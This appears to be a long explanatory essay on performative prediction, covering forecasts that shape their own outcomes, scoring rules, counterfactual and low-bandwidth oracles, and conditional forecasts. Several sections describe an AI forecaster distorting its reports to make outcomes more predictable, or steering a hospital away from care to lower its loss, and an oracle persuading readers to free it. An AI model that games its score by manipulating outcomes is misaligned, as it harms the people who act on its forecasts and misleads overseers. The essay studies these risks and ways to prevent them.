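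A forecast can be nearly right and still be far from the honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which 80% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. If the forecaster gives a lower forecast, the true probability falls by almost as much. A forecast of 0% produces a true probability of 2.4%, and her expected loss is then 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80%. An inspector who compared her forecasts with the results would find them very accurate, although she had almost eliminated an event that would have been likely under an honest forecast.

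To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the report with the best expected Brier score for each. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of these runs. The average distance between the report and the consistent forecast was larger, at 0.152.

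These figures describe forecasters with a great deal of influence. The line Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average slope of about 0.56 in the direction where the forecast has most effect, meaning that a one-point change in the forecast changes the actual probabilities by just over half a point. Few published forecasts have that much influence. The errors depended at least as much on the event as on the strength of the influence. They were larger when the consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances, because a forecaster gains more by pushing an outcome that is already likely.

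### Changing the scoring rule

For events with only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose stakes grow in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the reported probability. The best-scoring report then differs from the true probability by the slope of f divided by K. With K = 30, the best-scoring report for the strike is 31.4% and the true probability is 30.4%.

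The drawback of this scoring rule is that it penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With K = 30, it penalizes a mistake near 75% about 3.3 million times as heavily as a mistake of the same size near 25%. Nobody could pay a human forecaster this way, and an AI system trained on such a score might learn very little about the probabilities where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with the same guarantee has this defect. For a given amount of influence, the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

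Such a rule still favours some consistent forecasts over others. In the bank-run example, stakes that rise towards 100% favour a report near 90%, while the mirror-image rule, with stakes that rise towards 0%, favours one near 10%. The newspaper could therefore choose the rule that protects the depositors, as long as it knows in advance which outcome is bad.

With three or more outcomes, even an impractical rule can't make the error arbitrarily small. As long as the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. The reason is roughly that a lie about the relative chances of two outcomes can now change the chance of a third. In an election with three candidates, for example, a forecaster might exaggerate A's lead over B to drive voters to C. She gains by lying if her score barely depends on how she divides the probability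 between A and B but improves a lot when C becomes more likely.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also proves that no scoring rule is proper for every kind of influence, but it proposes a way around this. The newspaper could base the forecaster's pay on an estimate of her error alone, without the term that rewards certainty. A simple estimate uses two independent events with the same forecast p and the same true probability q, such as the deaths of two similar patients. If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². A forecaster who wants to keep this average low has no reason to make the outcome more certain. In the bank-run example, she would do equally well with 10%, 60% or 90%.

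This doesn't work for an event that happens only once, such as an election. It also doesn't help the patients in intensive care. The squared error is 0.04 for a forecast of 70% and at least 0.25 for any forecast that triggers extra care, so 70% still scores best. The forecaster no longer gains from certainty, but she is still rewarded for matching the outcome. Under the hospital's rule, the closest match is a forecast that leaves the patients on ordinary care.

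### Forecasters who learn from results

So far the forecaster has looked for the report with the best expected score, taking her own influence into account. This is the *accuracy-maximising report*, which the machine-learning literature calls "performatively optimal". A "performatively stable" report, by contrast, has the best expected score when the outcome probabilities it produces are taken as given. For the strike, 30% is stable because strikes then happen 30% of the time, and a forecaster who takes that rate as given can't do better than report 30%. A report of 15% is not stable because strikes then happen 25.5% of the time, and taking that rate as given, she would do better to report 25.5%.

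When forecasts are probabilities scored by a strictly proper rule, "performatively stable" means the same as "consistent". If we hold the true probability fixed at f(p), the best report is f(p), so p is the best report only if p = f(p). The 60% forecast of a bank run is therefore performatively stable, even though repeated updating leads away from it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal point usually more desirable because, by definition, it has the lowest loss. This makes sense for a navigation app if its loss measures drivers' delays, but much less sense for a published probability, because part of that loss reflects only how uncertain the outcome is, and depositors don't benefit when a bank failure becomes more predictable.

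Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the optimal point is much harder to find than a consistent one. A newspaper can check that 10% is consistent by publishing it many times and counting the runs. To discover that 100% scores better, it has to know how readers would react to figures it has never published, or publish them and see. A forecaster who only corrects her forecasts based on results may never find the better figure.

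If she publishes the last observed frequency each time, a forecast of 15% for the strike becomes 25.5%, then 28.7%, then 29.6%, and approaches 30%. Most AI systems learn in smaller steps. After each outcome y, the training program adjusts the forecast slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss (p − y)². It treats y as fixed, although the forecast may have influenced it. On average, the forecast therefore moves towards f(p), and it stops moving only when p = f(p).

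Programmers call this treatment a *stop-gradient*. A gradient is the set of derivatives that determines which way the program adjusts, and a stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when computing the gradient. At a forecast of 30%, with the true probability treated as constant, the derivative of the expected loss is zero and the forecast stays at 30%. When the forecast's influence on that probability is included, the derivative is 0.12 and the program lowers the forecast until it reaches 15%. Treutlein and Hudson, whose Alignment Forum post became part of the work by Oesterheld and colleagues, observe that ordinary training on observed outcomes behaves as if it had a stop-gradient, because the program has no formula for how the forecast changed the world.

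Small steps also help when people react strongly against a forecast. For the navigation app with a slope of −1.5, replacing each forecast with the latest result makes the errors grow. If the app moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest result, each update multiplies the error by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and the app settles on the correct forecast. Small steps do not make the 60% forecast of a bank run reachable. The newspaper would still end up at 10% or 90%, and whether the bank survives would depend on where the forecast happened to start. Treutlein and Hudson think this is safer than a system that picks the outcome to suit its score.

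Some learning methods come with a guarantee about *regret*, the difference between the forecaster's score and the best score she could have had. Treutlein and Hudson show that this guarantee favours honesty only if we calculate regret with the actual outcomes held fixed. Consider a forecaster who always says 15%. Given the strikes that actually happened, she would have scored better with 25.5%, so she has regret. If we also count how a different forecast would have changed the number of strikes, she has no regret, but an honest forecaster does, because saying 15% would have earned a better score.

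Prediction markets can also push forecasts towards consistency if every trader is small. In these markets, people bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast of its probability. A small trader can hardly move the price, so she can hardly affect the event and does best to bet on what she believes. In a simplified version, the market's forecast is the average of its traders' reports, and each trader's payment depends on her own Brier loss. The forecast of the strike is then 15% with one trader, 29.1% with ten and 29.9% with a hundred. The traders must act separately for this to work, because one forecaster who runs a hundred accounts and cares about their total score has the same incentives as one large trader.

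### How a system could still come to exploit its influence

An AI forecaster that learns only from recorded outcomes has no direct incentive to report 15%. Hudson lists four ways a system could still end up exploiting its influence.

A model could learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected score before choosing one, or its developers could program it to do so. If it also predicts readers' reactions well, it will choose the forecast that maximises accuracy. The stop-gradient applies to the training program and doesn't prevent the finished model from doing this.

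Selection among several systems could also favor forecasters that happen to make outcomes more predictable. This could occur without anyone intending it if a company tries out many versions of a forecaster and keeps those with the best scores, or if customers abandon the less accurate suppliers. In the strike example, the pressure would be weak because the expected losses differ by only 0.009. A company would need more than 6,000 independent forecasts from each version before the difference reached two standard errors. In the bank-run example, about 340 would be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same thing can happen inside a laboratory when developers automatically search for the learning program settings that give the best total score. Krueger and colleagues had already studied this effect in 2020, in experiments on systems that shift their own data.

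A system might also learn the wrong rule from historical data. Suppose it trains only on old records, which its forecasts can't change. "Report the true probability" and "report whatever gets the best expected score" then give the same answer to every training question, so the records don't favour either rule. The rules give different answers only once people start to act on the forecasts. A system that learned the first rule, and adjusts its belief to account for its own report, can settle only on a consistent forecast, while one that learned the second would report 15%.

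Hudson's last possibility is that developers build powerful systems without gradient-based training. Some methods that do use gradients already raise the same problem. With *policy gradients*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, the program tries different answers at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely. If it tries both 15% and 30% on real strikes, each answer is scored on outcomes it helped to cause, and 15% scores better. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about Q-learning, which estimates a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. Neither method causes this problem if all the training questions are about the past, because the answers can't change those outcomes.

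There is little experimental evidence on how likely any of this is. Hudson trained a small neural network to forecast the results of eight possible actions, and deliberately let the training program take into account how the forecasts affected the choice of action. The network learned to steer the choice towards actions whose results were easy to predict, and its forecasts for the other actions got worse. This confirms that a system will learn to use its influence if training rewards it for doing so, but not that ordinary training would have the same result. As of 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether language models distort their forecasts to make outcomes more predictable. A basic test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model the response function for the strike, tell it that it will be scored by Brier loss, and see whether it reports 30% or 15%. An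 answer of 15% would show that the model can find the better-scoring lie, but not that it would look for one without being told about the score.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system designed to block these routes. Its predictor would learn from a fixed collection of statements, and its training would never depend on what happened after anyone used its answers. Before releasing an answer, the system would use the predictor to estimate the answer's risk of causing harm, and would withhold it if the risk was too high. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their main argument is that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and training would not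 favour them.

The argument is theoretical, and it fits some harms better than others. A plot that takes thousands of well-chosen false answers is very unlikely to arise by accident, but to start a bank run the predictor would need to make only two errors: a forecast that is much too high, and an underestimate of the harm that publishing it would cause. The proposal also rules out ordinary commercial practice. A company that retrains its forecaster every month on the latest results and drops the worst-scoring versions lets the effects of old forecasts shape new ones in both of the ways that Bengio and colleagues want to prevent.

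## How should a predictor treat its own answer?

If an AI system forecasts bank runs for a newspaper, depositors will read its answer. The system could ignore this. It could consider its answer as a possible cause of a run and work out the effect of each answer it could give. Or it could forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

To compare these approaches in the bank-run example, we also need the chance of a run in a week when the newspaper prints nothing, which the response function doesn't cover. We'll assume it is 5%.

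### A predictor that leaves itself out

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine that answers questions about the future. Its staff gradually realise that a machine trained only to reduce its errors could steer events. An engineer explains that the machine can't easily calculate how its answer changes the outcome because it represents the answer and the expected event as the same thing. It therefore always puts the probability of the event given the answer at 100%.

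John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine needn't make self-fulfilling forecasts. A learning program treats data about itself like any other data. It might know that a computer in the newspaper's basement produces forecasts, but it would have no special awareness that it is that computer. It also couldn't use its answer as an input, because it wouldn't have the answer until it finished calculating. Maxwell calls this predictor a "dualist", after the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. If it had learned from weeks when the newspaper printed no figure, it would forecast 5%. Once depositors had read that forecast, the chance of a run would be 8.5%, so the forecast would be 3.5 points too low.

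Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of how this could go wrong. One commenter, evhub, replied that training favours simple models. A predictor that needs a detailed model of the newspaper's system would contain the same machinery twice, once to make predictions and once to describe how the system makes them. A simpler predictor would use one copy for both, and would in effect have recognised itself. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought it depended on the training data. Old records would be harmless, but if the company scores each answer on what happens afterwards, training favours predictors that find answers that stay true after publication. Maxwell agreed this was possible, but said it was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design he had in mind.

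A month later Maxwell found a problem with his own proposal, which he described in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). A predictor can produce self-fulfilling forecasts even if it has no information about itself, as long as it treats some system's forecasts as usually correct. Suppose it writes a story about next week and revises it until every part fits. The story has to include the figure in the newspaper. If the first draft has the newspaper printing 65%, the depositors' response makes the chance of a run 66%. But the predictor treats the newspaper as always right, so it changes the printed figure to 66%, which changes the depositors' response again. After twenty revisions the printed figure is 89.9%, whereas a first draft of 55% would have led to 10%. The newspaper went through the same steps earlier by correcting its forecast every week, but here the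 predictor goes through them before any weeks pass or any real depositor acts.

Maxwell admits that this wouldn't always happen, since a revision that repairs one part of the story can spoil another. He also describes how nested simulations could lead to a consistent forecast. A predictor that tries to model the newspaper's system in detail may end up simulating a system that simulates itself, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. If the innermost simulation crashes, the one around it computes what depositors would do after such a crash, the next computes what they would do after reading that forecast, and each layer moves the answer one step closer to consistency.

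The winning comment, from a user called Bunthut, needs no such chain. Suppose the predictor has only a crude belief about the newspaper's system, that it always prints the highest figure that will come true. The predictor works out that this figure is 90%, concludes that there will very probably be a run, and answers 90%. Both the answer and the belief are correct, because the system is the predictor itself. If it had believed that the system always prints the lowest such figure, it would have answered 10% and also been correct.

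Leaving the predictor out of its own model is therefore a weak safeguard for a newspaper whose forecasts people already trust. The model can still include the predictor's influence under another label, and the predictor's answer then depends on accidents such as the first draft of a story.

### When several answers would be true

A predictor that counts its answer as a cause will find that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be true if printed. It has to pick one, and its choice affects the depositors even if it picks at random. If it were equally likely to pick each figure, the average risk of a run would be 53%. Demski, replying to Maxwell, observes that once a system deliberately looks for answers that will come true, someone has to address which one it selects.

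Several rules are possible, and they lead to very different weeks for the bank.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Printed figure | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Best for depositors, among true answers | 10% | 10% |
| Best for depositors, true or false | 0% | 8.1% |
| Follow past results, starting from 55% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow past results, starting from 65% | 90% | 90% |
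| Print nothing | none | 5% |

As before, depositors do worst when the newspaper is drawn towards certainty, and when it follows past results, the outcome depends on its starting figure. In this example, the risk is 10% if the newspaper prints only a true forecast and 8.1% if it is willing to print a falsely comforting one, so honesty adds only 1.9 points. Readers who discovered the falsehood would believe the next forecast less, which would probably do more harm than the 1.9-point reduction would do good.

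Printing nothing is best here only because we assumed a 5% chance of a run without a forecast. If rumours had already raised that chance to 30%, printing a forecast of 10% would lower it to 10%, so the forecast would be accurate and would prevent many runs. The newspaper can't tell whether silence is the cautious choice unless it knows what depositors would do without a forecast.

Choosing the forecast that is "best for depositors" also requires a value judgement that people may dispute. The newspaper's readers may include investors who have bet on the bank's failure. Depositors themselves may disagree if the bank is insolvent, since an early run could leave more money for those who are slow to withdraw than a collapse a year later. A company that wants its predictor to choose well has to build such a judgement into the system. The system then steers events towards a goal, which the oracle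 design was supposed to avoid. The company could instead have the predictor give all the consistent forecasts privately to an editor, who would choose between them and could be asked to defend the choice.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem in individual beliefs. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves asked what it would be rational to believe if we treated forming a belief as a choice and judged it by its expected accuracy. In one case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any degree of confidence matches his chance. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are tied as the most accurate beliefs, so accuracy gives Bob no reason to prefer the one that keeps him alive. In another case, Alice's boss dislikes confident people, and her chance of promotion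 is one minus her confidence that she will get it, so her confidence matches her chance only at 50%.

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a more ordinary example. People who think they can improve tend to practise and become competent, while people who think they can't tend not to try, so either belief can be true of the person who holds it.

Greaves's hardest case involves several beliefs at once. Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, x is 1, and each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5. Her expected Brier loss for the ten is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could convince herself that there is no child on the grass, all ten would certainly come out, and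 she could predict this perfectly. Her total loss would then be 1, all of it from her plainly false belief about the first child.

Most people think it would be irrational for Emily to deny what she sees, however much accuracy she gains elsewhere. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory, which judges choices by what they cause, handles most of her cases well, but no theory she examined gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's. The problem matters for any forecaster judged by its total score. A system that answers hundreds of questions about financial markets might improve its total by telling one blatant falsehood about a large bank, if the resulting panic made all the other questions easier to answer.

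### Choosing the best answer among the true ones

One rule that forbids Emily's bargain puts truth first and benefits second. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, calls this rule "fixed-point decision theory" and credits it to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with its own estimate of the response function, which is how it thinks the world would respond to each belief it could hold. Its belief must be a fixed point, so that the agent doesn't expect the belief to refute itself. Among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the best expected consequences. In the bank run, an agent that wants to protect depositors would choose 10%.

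Demski hoped that the same rule could explain all decisions. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident that it will. Then "the motor will turn on" and "the motor will stay off" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot controls the motor by choosing which one to believe. It wouldn't need a separate list of possible actions. But it would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and Demski concluded that it often couldn't.

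The bank run shows why. Suppose the newspaper has printed 90% for years and has been right. It considers two theories about how its readers respond. Under the first, which is true, printing 10% would lead to a 10% chance of a run. Under the second, the chance of a run is always halfway between the printed figure and 90%, so printing 10% would lead to a 50% chance. Both theories predict a 90% chance of a run when the newspaper prints 90%, so no number of weeks at 90% will show which is right. If the newspaper gives them equal weight, it expects that printing 10% would lead to a 30% chance of a run. So 10% looks false, and 90% is the only figure that looks true. A single month at 10% would give the newspaper strong evidence that 10% is a better honest answer, but its commitment to honesty keeps it from printing a figure it believes to be false.

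Learning also tends to lead away from some fixed points and towards others, as it led away from 60% and towards 10% or 90%. Demski illustrates the danger with an imaginary broadcaster, the Popular News Network. It reports as accurately as it can and, when several forecasts would be true, picks the one with the fewest bank runs. But the actual number of runs keeps exceeding the forecast by about 5%. The reporters honestly raise each new forecast to match the last result, and after about 14 rounds the number of runs has doubled. The executives then tell the reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. This would reverse the trend, since each published forecast would be about 5.5% lower than the one before. But the forecasts would no longer be anyone's real estimate, and viewers who noticed the practice could reverse the cut themselves.

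A reviewer of Demski's post saw nothing wrong with limiting the choice to fixed points that learning leads towards. The reviewer also sketched how an agent could compare the records of two switches to discover which one it controls. In the bank run, the limit does no harm because learning leads towards the 10% fixed point. It would do harm where the good outcome is an unstable fixed point, as in the Popular News Network example.

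### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the answer

The newspaper could avoid choosing among true answers by asking what would happen in a week when nobody reads the answer. That question has a single correct answer, 5%, whatever the response function. It is hard to make the system answer that question and to score the answer fairly. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) solved this with a *counterfactual oracle*. It works as follows for the bank run, if the newspaper hides 1 answer in 100.

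1. The newspaper asks for the probability of a run next week, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody can see yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. In 99 cases out of 100, the newspaper ends the oracle's session with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits a week, checks whether there was a run, and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

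The oracle's expected reward is therefore

0.01 × (expected score if nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0.

The oracle's answer can't affect the outcome in the only case that is scored, so the uncertainty of that outcome is fixed. With the Brier loss, the oracle does best by reporting exactly 5% and gains nothing by making a run more certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to work even for a superintelligent oracle that could persuade its readers to set it free. Such an oracle has no reason to try, because its reward is already zero by the time anyone reads the message.

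The best answer is the same whether the newspaper hides 1 answer in 100 or 1 in 2, but the predictor learns more slowly when fewer answers are hidden. A weekly newspaper that hides 1 answer in 100 scores one forecast about every two years, and would need nearly two centuries to score a hundred. The method suits questions that people ask thousands of times a day, or predictors that have already learned most of what they need from old records.

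Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecast. When investors did read it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where nobody read the forecast, and its error in those cases fell to zero. The forecasts that investors read stayed wrong. For example, the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6 on its own, and the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The experiment confirms that the training works as intended in a simulation where the researchers chose how profits respond to forecasts.

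### A forecast that serves as a warning

The counterfactual oracle does very well in the intensive-care ward. A patient whose forecast stays hidden gets ordinary care, so the oracle reports a 90% chance of dying. Doctors who read this figure give extra care, which makes the patient's actual risk far lower than 90%, but the patient needs that forecast because it triggers the extra care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that when we ask about future dangers, we want answers that will prevent themselves from coming true.

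Hiding forecasts would lead to about five extra deaths in the ward. Of 700 patients, about seven would have their forecasts hidden, and about six of those would die instead of one or two. Total deaths would be about 145, compared with 140 if every patient got extra care and 490 under the calibrated system described earlier. A hospital might still find it hard to justify withholding a warning from a particular patient. *Counterfactual Planning* proposes a variant that hides forecasts only inside the model the system uses to choose its answers, so the real doctors always see the forecasts. This would prevent the five extra deaths, but the hospital would have no new cases for checking whether the model is right about untreated patients. Records from before the hospital began using forecasts could serve this purpose until treatments or patients changed.

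Readers also need to know what kind of forecast they are reading. If the ward's doctors compare the printed 90% with the 20% who die, the oracle will seem very inaccurate. They need the hidden cases to tell whether the extra care worked or the alarm was false. If they lose faith in the forecasts and stop acting on them, more patients will die, which will make the forecasts accurate.

In the bank run, the forecast for an unread week is less useful. The newspaper prints 5%, the true chance becomes 8.5%, and depositors would have been slightly better off with no forecast. If the bank were in trouble and the chance of a run without a forecast were 70%, the newspaper would print 70% and the chance would rise to 71.8%. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run, but nothing in its design makes it avoid one. An advantage over ordinary learning is that the oracle's forecast would stay at 70%, because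 it learns only from the hidden weeks. A newspaper that corrected its 70% forecast from the public results would end up at 90%.

Even that depends on how well the hidden weeks represent a world without the forecast. Readers who are used to a weekly figure may take its absence as bad news, unless the newspaper has told them about the random draw. They may also still be thinking about last week's forecast.

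### Leaks and other forecasters

The guarantee fails if someone reads a hidden answer. For a single probability, the damage is small. If 1% of hidden answers leak to all the depositors, the answer has a hundredth of its usual influence on the scored outcomes, and the error this can encourage is at most half the steepest slope, or about 0.6 of a percentage point. A long written answer is more dangerous, because even a rare reader might act on instructions in it. The automatic judge is another weak point. If it takes its data on bank runs from a website that the oracle's answer can alter, the oracle can earn its reward without predicting anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the judge cannot be manipulated, and they limit the oracle to questions whose outcomes an automatic judge can measure. Someone who asks whether a new treatment works has to test it even when the answer is hidden,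 because otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against.

A less obvious failure occurs when an editor finds that the answer is hidden and asks a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts this, it will forecast a week in which the newspaper prints the second oracle's answer, rather than a week without a figure. If the two are copies that give the same answer p, the best answer is the p for which p = f(p), and 90% is possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the owner must not ask another oracle the same question after hiding an answer.

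A newspaper can follow this rule, but it can't stop depositors who find no figure in the paper from asking a rival's AI system. Maxwell's follow-up post suggests asking for a forecast on the assumption that people ignore this predictor and every other powerful predictor, now and in future. This defines the question properly, but gives up the main strength of the counterfactual oracle, which is that its answers can be checked. The newspaper can withhold its own forecast for a week and score it against what happens, but nobody can arrange a week without anyone's forecasts.

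### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, for questions where hiding the answer isn't practical. It can only choose from a list of answers that its owners consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange, so it can't write a persuasive message. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterward.

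The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could spread a harmful message over many replies that are each harmless on their own. Several oracles could also split such a message between them. If messages of up to five bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, the owners might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe only if the owners can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

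A short list prevents manipulation through clever wording, but not self-fulfilling forecasts. If the newspaper asks "Will there be a run, yes or no?" and rewards correct answers, a printed "no" is right 91.9% of the time and a printed "yes" is right 94.6% of the time. The oracle therefore answers yes, and the bank very probably fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and recommend the design only for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. The bank-run question fails their test because the best answer would be "no" if nobody read it. The owners would need to know roughly how people respond to answers to tell which questions are safe to ask.

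### Forecasting faster than people can react

A forecast also has no influence on its outcome if the outcome arrives before anyone can respond. Epidemiologists used short horizons for a closely related reason during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) collected forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks in autumn 2020. The teams forecast up to four weeks ahead, but the organisers concentrated their evaluation on the first two weeks because they had concluded that forecasts of cases more than 12 days ahead depended too much on restrictions that governments had not yet announced. They allowed longer horizons for deaths because new restrictions take longer to affect deaths, which lag infections.

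The results support their caution. One week ahead, the median of the teams' forecasts missed the number of new German cases by about 11,500 on average, while a forecast that repeated the previous week's number missed by about 18,500. Two weeks ahead, the median forecast did worse than the repeated number, missing by about 37,600 compared with 32,700. This was partly because cases levelled off after a partial lockdown in November, while many models kept predicting increases.

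Bracher and colleagues were worried about government decisions in general and did not measure how much the forecasts influenced them. But a government that tightens restrictions because of a forecast needs time to act, and the effect takes more time to appear in case numbers, so a short horizon also removes most of the forecast's own influence. Unlike a hidden answer, a short-range forecast can be made public and scored every time. Hospitals can use it to plan staff and beds, which doesn't change how many people are already infected, but it doesn't show how to prevent those infections.

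Most of the models did not account for future policy changes. Their forecasts for three and four weeks ahead therefore describe what would happen if restrictions stayed the same, much as the counterfactual oracle describes what would happen if nobody read its answer. When the restrictions change, nobody can tell from the case numbers whether such a projection was good.

For a short horizon to prevent a forecast from influencing the outcome, it has to be shorter than the time people take to react, and depositors can react within minutes. A forecast of a bank run that came too late to influence depositors would also come too late to help them.

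### Separating the forecast from the decision to publish

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would form theories to explain its data and use them to estimate probabilities. The predictor they described in 2026 continues this work and combines two of the approaches above. Its training never depends on what happens after people use its answers, so it gets no reward for choosing an answer for its effects. Before anyone releases an answer, a separate check considers those effects by having the predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm.

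For the newspaper, the check would be the question "How likely is a run if we print 90%?" This is much easier to handle than "How likely is a run?" because it specifies the printed figure. It has one correct answer, 90%, and nobody outside the newspaper sees that answer. If the newspaper blocks any figure that carries more than a 20% risk of a run, it would block 60% and 90% and allow 10%. In the intensive-care ward, where no forecast is consistent, the question still has a clear answer for every figure. Someone still has to decide whose values set the 20% limit, but the limit is a number that people can see and argue about.

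Blocking an answer can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If the newspaper leaves out its weekly figure only when the figure is dangerous, depositors will soon learn what a blank space means. The counterfactual oracle's random draw would help. If the newspaper also left out its figure at random in 1 week out of 100, and dangerous figures came up once in 1,000 weeks, only about 9% of blank spaces would be due to a dangerous figure.

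## Does forecasting each option separately solve the problem?

People who receive a forecast can ask what would happen if they made a particular choice, just as the newspaper can ask what would happen if it printed a particular figure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, illustrates this with a simplified epidemic in which any single figure for the chance of many cases is wrong. If the forecast is above 50%, the government orders people to keep their distance, and few cases follow. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing, and many cases follow.

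The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each thing the government might do, such as a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. If the government orders distancing and few cases follow, both forecasts are right, since doing nothing would have led to many cases. The forecaster still influences the epidemic, but only by influencing what the government does, because the chance of many cases under each option doesn't depend on what she publishes.

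### What the forecast has to be conditional on

Boeken and colleagues prove that forecasting each option separately works if two conditions hold. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the recipient's action, and it must take into account anything else that influences both the action and the outcome. Exactly one conditional forecast is then correct. If either condition fails, a correct forecast may still exist, but for any pattern of causes that violates a condition, they can construct a case in which every conditional forecast is wrong.

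The epidemic forecast would fail the first requirement if the public read it too. People who learn that cases will soar without an order may stay at home without one, and the forecast for "no order" would then prevent the outcome it predicted, just as the single forecast did. The forecaster could fix this by making each forecast conditional on how many people stay at home as well as on what the government does. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures separately for several scenarios of future air pollution.

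A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose half the patients in an intensive-care unit are frail, which the doctors can see at the bedside but the forecaster can't. With extra care, 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die. If the forecaster puts mortality with extra care at 30% or less, the doctors feel reassured and reserve the extra care for the frail, so 40% of those who receive it die. If she puts it above 30%, they give it to everyone, and 25% die. The forecast affects patients only through the care they get, but no figure for "mortality with extra care" is right, because the forecast changes which patients receive that care. If the forecaster knew who was frail, she could give separate figures of 40% and 10%, and both would be right whatever the doctors did.

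### How an adviser can steer the choice

A correct conditional forecast is useful only if the forecaster wants to give it. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm published the standard example of what can go wrong. Hudson builds on it, as do Boeken and colleagues. Suppose a company can run project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance. It asks an adviser for a forecast of each, runs the project with the higher forecast, and pays her according to her Brier loss on that project.

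| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project the company runs | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 51% | B | 0.255 |

The adviser does best by understating A. The company then runs B, her forecast for B is exactly right, and she isn't penalized for her false forecast for A because nobody finds out how A would have gone. Overstating B would also get the company to run it, as in the last row, but she would be penalized for that lie because the company would test it. As with single forecasts, she gains from a more certain outcome, and here she gets it by leading the company to choose an option that is more likely to fail.

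She has no motive to steer the choice if the best project is also the most predictable. If A had a 95% chance of success and B a 60% chance, honest forecasts would give her the lowest expected loss. Steering is a danger mainly when the best option is uncertain and a worse one is almost certain to fail.

Hudson's intensive care example fits that description. If the adviser is honest, she forecasts 90% mortality on ordinary care and 20% with extra care, the hospital provides the extra care, and her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she instead falsely claims that extra care would raise mortality to 95%, the hospital keeps the patients on ordinary care, 90% of them die as she forecast, and her expected loss is only 0.09. Of the 700 patients considered earlier, 630 would die instead of 140, yet her forecasts would look perfectly calibrated when compared with the hospital's records.

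The same result can happen by accident. If an adviser mistakenly believes that extra care is harmful and says so, the hospital will avoid it, and no new patients will receive the care that would show she was wrong. Conditional forecasts therefore need some protection against honest error as well as manipulation.

### Why an ordinary score can't prevent steering

Let q be the chance of success for the option the recipient chooses. An adviser who forecasts that option correctly has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q). For her to always prefer the option most likely to succeed, this loss would have to fall steadily as q rises. It instead rises from 0.1875 at q = 25% to 0.25 at 50%, then falls back to 0.1875 at 75%. The Brier loss treats success and failure alike, so it gives her no reason to prefer a project with a 75% chance of success to one with a 25% chance.

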